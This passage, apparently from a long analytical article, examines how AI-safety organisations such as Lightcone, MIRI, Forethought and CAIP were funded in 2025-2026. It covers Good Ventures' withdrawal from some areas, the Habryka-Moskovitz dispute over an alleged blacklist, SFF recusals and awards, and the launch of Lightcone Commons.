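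Some of the small groups may just have been too small for large funders. Manifund counted 226 public grants by Coefficient Giving in 2025, an average of $1.5 million to $1.8 million each, depending on the source for the total. That is roughly what CAIP spent in a year and at least five times AI Safety Camp's full target. EA Funds, which runs several small grant programmes, says that many institutional funders don't make grants of around $25,000, though a first grant of that size often decides whether a pilot project runs. AI Safety Camp once needed a similar amount, $28,000, for a minimal edition.

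The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) spreads its money quite differently. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommends $34.33 million for 89 organisations, including about $29 million for work on AI. Four of the six largest awards went to groups that mainly try to inform or persuade the public and officials: the AI Futures Project ($2.04 million), which wrote *AI 2027*; the AI Policy Institute ($1.64 million), which polls Americans about AI; MIRI; and Palisade Research ($1.13 million), which demonstrates dangerous behaviour by AI systems. Lightcone received the fifth largest award.

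Public advocacy and community infrastructure therefore had an institutional funder in 2025, but it was about a tenth the size of Coefficient Giving. Conceptual research received much less. SFF awarded $200,000 to CLR and $103,000 to Forethought. Forethought's grant was less than 3% of what it later asked for in its appeal.

### How Lightcone lost its largest funder

In September 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $4.5 million over two years for Lightcone, which then ran shared offices as well as LessWrong. In 2023 it recommended $2.96 million, also over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 was an exit grant for everything else. Excluding the exit grant, support fell from $2.25 million a year to about $1.3 million, a cut of 42%.

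Habryka later said that Open Philanthropy had taken six months over the request and then told him, while he was still expecting to explain his plans, that it wasn't interested in any of Lightcone's projects except LessWrong. The other projects included software that lets several donors and evaluators choose grants together, an earlier version of which SFF uses to distribute its money. Habryka thought Open Philanthropy had rejected this work early on or had never really considered it.

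In 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of smaller areas, which together made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one field. It said that supporting so many strategies had stretched its leaders too thin, and that they wanted to concentrate on work they felt more committed to and had time to engage with. It added that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and was "not reflective of the value of their work". Good Ventures expected to miss significant opportunities and hoped other donors would take some of them up.

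Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, shared the news on the Effective Altruism Forum in a post also called *An update from Good Ventures*. He apologised to the grantees and called the field's dependence on one funder a structural risk. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would have to be more selective about what it recommended to Good Ventures, so he expected the opportunities left for other funders to look better than before.

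Eli Rose, who thought Lightcone a reasonable choice for donors who shared its goals, had been in charge of evaluating it at Open Philanthropy. He wrote in a comment on the 2024 appeal that because Good Ventures had left the area, Open Philanthropy never decided whether to keep funding Lightcone or by how much, and that he wasn't sure what it would have decided. He thought LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum had been strongly positive for AI safety but had no strong opinion on Lightcone's other projects.

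A year later Lightcone Infrastructure quoted Rose in its own appeal. His praise for the two websites appears in the main text, but readers have to click to open the section where he says that Open Philanthropy hadn't reached a decision and that he didn't know what it would have decided. Lightcone also says in the appeal that every institution that ever funded it considers it highly cost-effective. Rose's comment supports that claim for LessWrong's past work, but not for Lighthaven or for the next million dollars.

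### The "blacklist"

In December 2025, Habryka wrote that Coefficient Giving still appeared to have "some kind of blacklist" that stopped it recommending grants to Lightcone. He had first made the charge in 2024, in a long public exchange with Dustin Moskovitz soon after Good Ventures announced a change it presented as a shorter list of priorities. Habryka argued that AI safety was still on the list and Lightcone worked on it, and concluded that Good Ventures was excluding particular methods, associations and conclusions.

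Moskovitz objected to what he took as an accusation of lying, but he confirmed much of the substance. He had first tried to remove individual problem grants, but found he couldn't predict in advance which ones would cause trouble. He felt responsible for what grantees did, but he couldn't know them all and didn't fully trust Open Philanthropy's judgement about them. So he made broad exclusions and accepted that they would cut off some valuable work. He said he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community, the circle around LessWrong, even if funding it seemed worthwhile on balance. Habryka called this a reasonable summary, though he still thought the announcement should have been plainer.

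The two men therefore agree on most of the facts. Good Ventures stopped funding a category of grantees without reassessing each one, which is close to what Habryka means by a blacklist. They disagree about whether that was sensible. Habryka thinks a funder should judge a group by its effect on AI risk, and that it is extreme to exclude a whole community over a disagreement about its norms. Moskovitz thought the community gave too much room to people with fringe opinions and should be funded by people who sincerely share its approach.

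Moskovitz's reasons for avoiding some projects matter to smaller donors. One was personal, since a famous billionaire has to explain and defend his grants in a way that someone giving $2,000 doesn't. But he also thought that some unusual projects made things harder for the rest of the movement. If he is right, money from other donors adds to the harm. He didn't draw this conclusion himself, and wanted other funders to take these projects on so that more people would share the work of deciding about them and defending them.

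Habryka replied that the unusual work had brought in other money. He argued that Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb had all become donors partly because of groups like MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Moskovitz found it hard to believe that they wouldn't have given otherwise, and suspected that a different approach could have attracted far more people. All three donors supported Lightcone after larger funders had left, which fits Habryka's account but can't show how much a more conventional movement would have raised.

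### Recusals, research-only grants and small funds

SFF has no rule against funding Lightcone, but Habryka estimates that about half of SFF's recommenders usually have to abstain. If six recommenders would each give the hypothetical Tern Institute $100,000, it would get $600,000. If three of them had to abstain because they were friends of its director, it would get $300,000, and the other three would have to give twice as much to make up the difference. SFF's actual method is more complicated, because Tallinn decides how far to defer to each recommender, but abstentions still push grants down.

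The 2025 awards are consistent with this. That year's recommenders worked in three tracks, called Main, Freedom and Fairness. Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who run MIRI, were two of the six Main Track recommenders. MIRI got $46,000 from that track and $1.56 million from the Freedom Track. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has ties to Lightcone, was one of the three Freedom Track recommenders. Lightcone got $26,000 from that track and $1.25 million from the Main Track. SFF doesn't publish who abstained, and the other recommenders may have had different preferences.

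If abstentions halved Lightcone's award, it would have received about $2.6 million without them, the most of any group in the round. This assumes the absent recommenders would have agreed with those who stayed. They might have been more generous because they were friends, which is why SFF excludes them. Tallinn pays only half of Lightcone's awards because of the FTX advance, so the $1.31 million award provided at most about $656,000 in cash.

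Several newer programmes pay only for research. Habryka names the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and the AI companies' grant schemes. These could pay a scientist who posts on the Alignment Forum but not the people who run it, so a donor can't judge the forum's quality from their not funding it. Apart Research could similarly get grants for projects but not for the organisation behind them.

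Small funds can change course when one or two people leave. The leadership of EA Funds, which ran both the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, had warned that fund managers were hard to hire and new chairs would be hard to find. Open Philanthropy wanted the two funds to rely less on its opinion of them, so it offered to match other people's gifts, which made the funds' budgets depend more on how many other donors they could find. The Long-Term Future Fund was short of money when it turned Apart down, and Manifund was warning applicants of delays during a "transitional period" shortly before the fund closed in 2026.

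### Were the funders simply unimpressed?

The rival explanation is that funders considered these groups and preferred others. Coefficient Giving says that it will keep refusing good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets, and that its main constraint is a shortage of staff time. A good group that meets the funder's rules can therefore still go unfunded.

This is hard to check when funders don't explain their decisions. Luke Muehlhauser, a senior grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, once warned that people can't infer the reason for a refusal from the refusal itself, and that most of the guesses he had seen were wrong. A reader replying to the post, *lukeprog's quick takes*, noticed that he hadn't said whether Good Ventures would accept recommendations for right-of-centre policy groups, and guessed that it wouldn't, because he would otherwise have said so. The guess was apparently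 correct, since Berger announced on 1 October 2025 that Good Ventures was now open to a wider range of recommendations in right-of-centre AI policy.

When a rule imposed from above stops a funder from supporting a group, there is usually evidence of it. The funder's own staff may recommend the group to other donors, or funders outside the rule may keep supporting it. Sometimes the funding returns when the rule changes, although the work hasn't. If funders think poorly of the work, several are more likely to refuse, even though they have separate money and no rule in common. CAIP looks more like the second case, because it asked eight funders and donors and got nothing.

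Lightcone seems to have lost Open Philanthropy funding both through a judgement about its projects and through a rule. Open Philanthropy stopped paying for Lightcone's projects outside LessWrong in 2023, a year before Good Ventures announced its withdrawal. Habryka says the staff weren't interested, so that cut was probably a judgement about the projects, if a hasty one. But Moskovitz has said he first tried more selective cuts, so his preferences may already have played a part in 2023. The later loss of funding is more clearly the result of a rule. Open Philanthropy renewed its support for LessWrong in 2023, Rose still thought well of the site in 2024, and the staff never reached a decision because the money was no longer available. SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which the rule didn't bind, both gave Lightcone money in 2025.

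A donor who wants to make up for Good Ventures' withdrawal therefore has a stronger reason to fund the website than the venue. But Lightcone doesn't accept earmarked gifts, and the venue used 45% of the money in 2025.

Coefficient Giving's staff recommended Forethought and Good Ventures declined to fund it, but a general ban on such work may not be the reason. Berger's announcement of October 2025 also said that Good Ventures would now consider some work in macrostrategy, Forethought's field, case by case. When Forethought published its appeal seven weeks later, Good Ventures had recently confirmed that the group didn't suit its preferences. If that confirmation came after the change, a general ban can't explain it, because Good Ventures was already willing to consider such groups.

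SFF had no such restriction, and it awarded Forethought $103,000, about a quarter of the round's average of $386,000. All three tracks contributed, but none gave more than $66,000. SFF doesn't publish its reasons, but the recommenders may have thought Forethought didn't need the money, since private donors were giving it millions. They may also have found its papers less urgent than the work of groups that received more. A donor therefore has to weigh favourable assessments from the staff of two large funders against a refusal by one funder's owners and a small award from a panel that was free to give much more.

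### Where the new money of 2026 went

The clearest sign of a change is Moskovitz's $10 million gift to MIRI in early 2026, less than two years after he explained why he was withdrawing from the community that MIRI helped to create. MIRI thanked him but did not report his reasons. He may have changed his mind about that community, or he may have come to see MIRI as separate from it, since by then MIRI was mainly warning the public about AI. He may also have found it easier to support a group once than to take responsibility for a whole area every year.

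He also put money into Lightcone's new platform. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) announced quarterly funding rounds in which donors read applications, choose evaluators whose judgement they trust and divide the cost of projects they all want to support. Each funder pays in proportion to the total they are giving away. If Tallinn brings $10 million and Moskovitz $5 million, and both want the Tern Institute to have $300,000, Tallinn pays $200,000 and Moskovitz $100,000. If Moskovitz thinks Tern should get only $150,000, he pays $50,000 and Tallinn pays the rest. Neither can block a grant that the other wants to make.

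This arrangement suits a donor with Moskovitz's objections, because the people who choose each grant are responsible for it. It also revives the kind of work Open Philanthropy stopped funding in 2023. Habryka complained in 2025 that Lightcone lacked the money to develop its funding software, and that he felt uncomfortable applying to any programme Open Philanthropy ran.

Lightcone now earns a 3% fee on the grants. On a first round of about $20 million, that would be $600,000, including about $150,000 from Moskovitz's share, though Lightcone gives large funders a discount. Four such rounds a year would bring in up to $2.4 million, more than the $2 million Lightcone needed from donors to get through 2026. Some of the fee has to pay for running the platform, and nobody has promised four rounds, but the platform could give Lightcone an income that doesn't depend on December appeals.

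The Commons adds fewer new sources of money than its list of funders suggests. Tallinn and Moskovitz provide about $15 million of the roughly $24 million listed, and Tallinn's $10 million depends on others giving as much. Two of the Commons' evaluators, Soares and Mowshowitz, were also evaluators in SFF's 2025 round. Mowshowitz describes his new role in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Habryka are also evaluators for the Commons. In the podcast *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka argued for a second process on the grounds that SFF has been cautious and opinionated about which grants it allows. The first recommendations were due on 23 October 2026, and it isn't yet clear which groups they favoured.

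Larger sums are coming from donors other than Good Ventures. Berger (2026) says in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from such donors in 2025, more than double the 2024 figure, and expects the AI boom to produce a surge of philanthropy. These donors may not share Good Ventures' preferences, so a Coefficient Giving recommendation can now bring money to a group that Good Ventures won't fund. Longview's published total rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, to give about $250 million to its AI programme in 2026, after giving nothing in 2025.

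Little of this money seems aimed at the groups that appealed. The OpenAI Foundation's programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people, so research fits, but MIRI's advocacy and Lightcone's websites don't obviously fit. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit that plans to give $100 million in 2026, is a closer match for CLR because it supports work on cooperation between advanced AI systems. CLR may have received funding from it, but neither organisation has announced a grant.

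Manifund and Lightcone Infrastructure tell founders, on the page for their joint start-up programme, to expect "vast torrents" of giving from Anthropic employees and the OpenAI Foundation. This is a sales pitch about future giving. No group that appealed in 2025 has reported a large gift from either source, although Forethought keeps its donors private and an anonymous donor gave MIRI $2.9 million. Lightcone was still asking for donations in August 2026.
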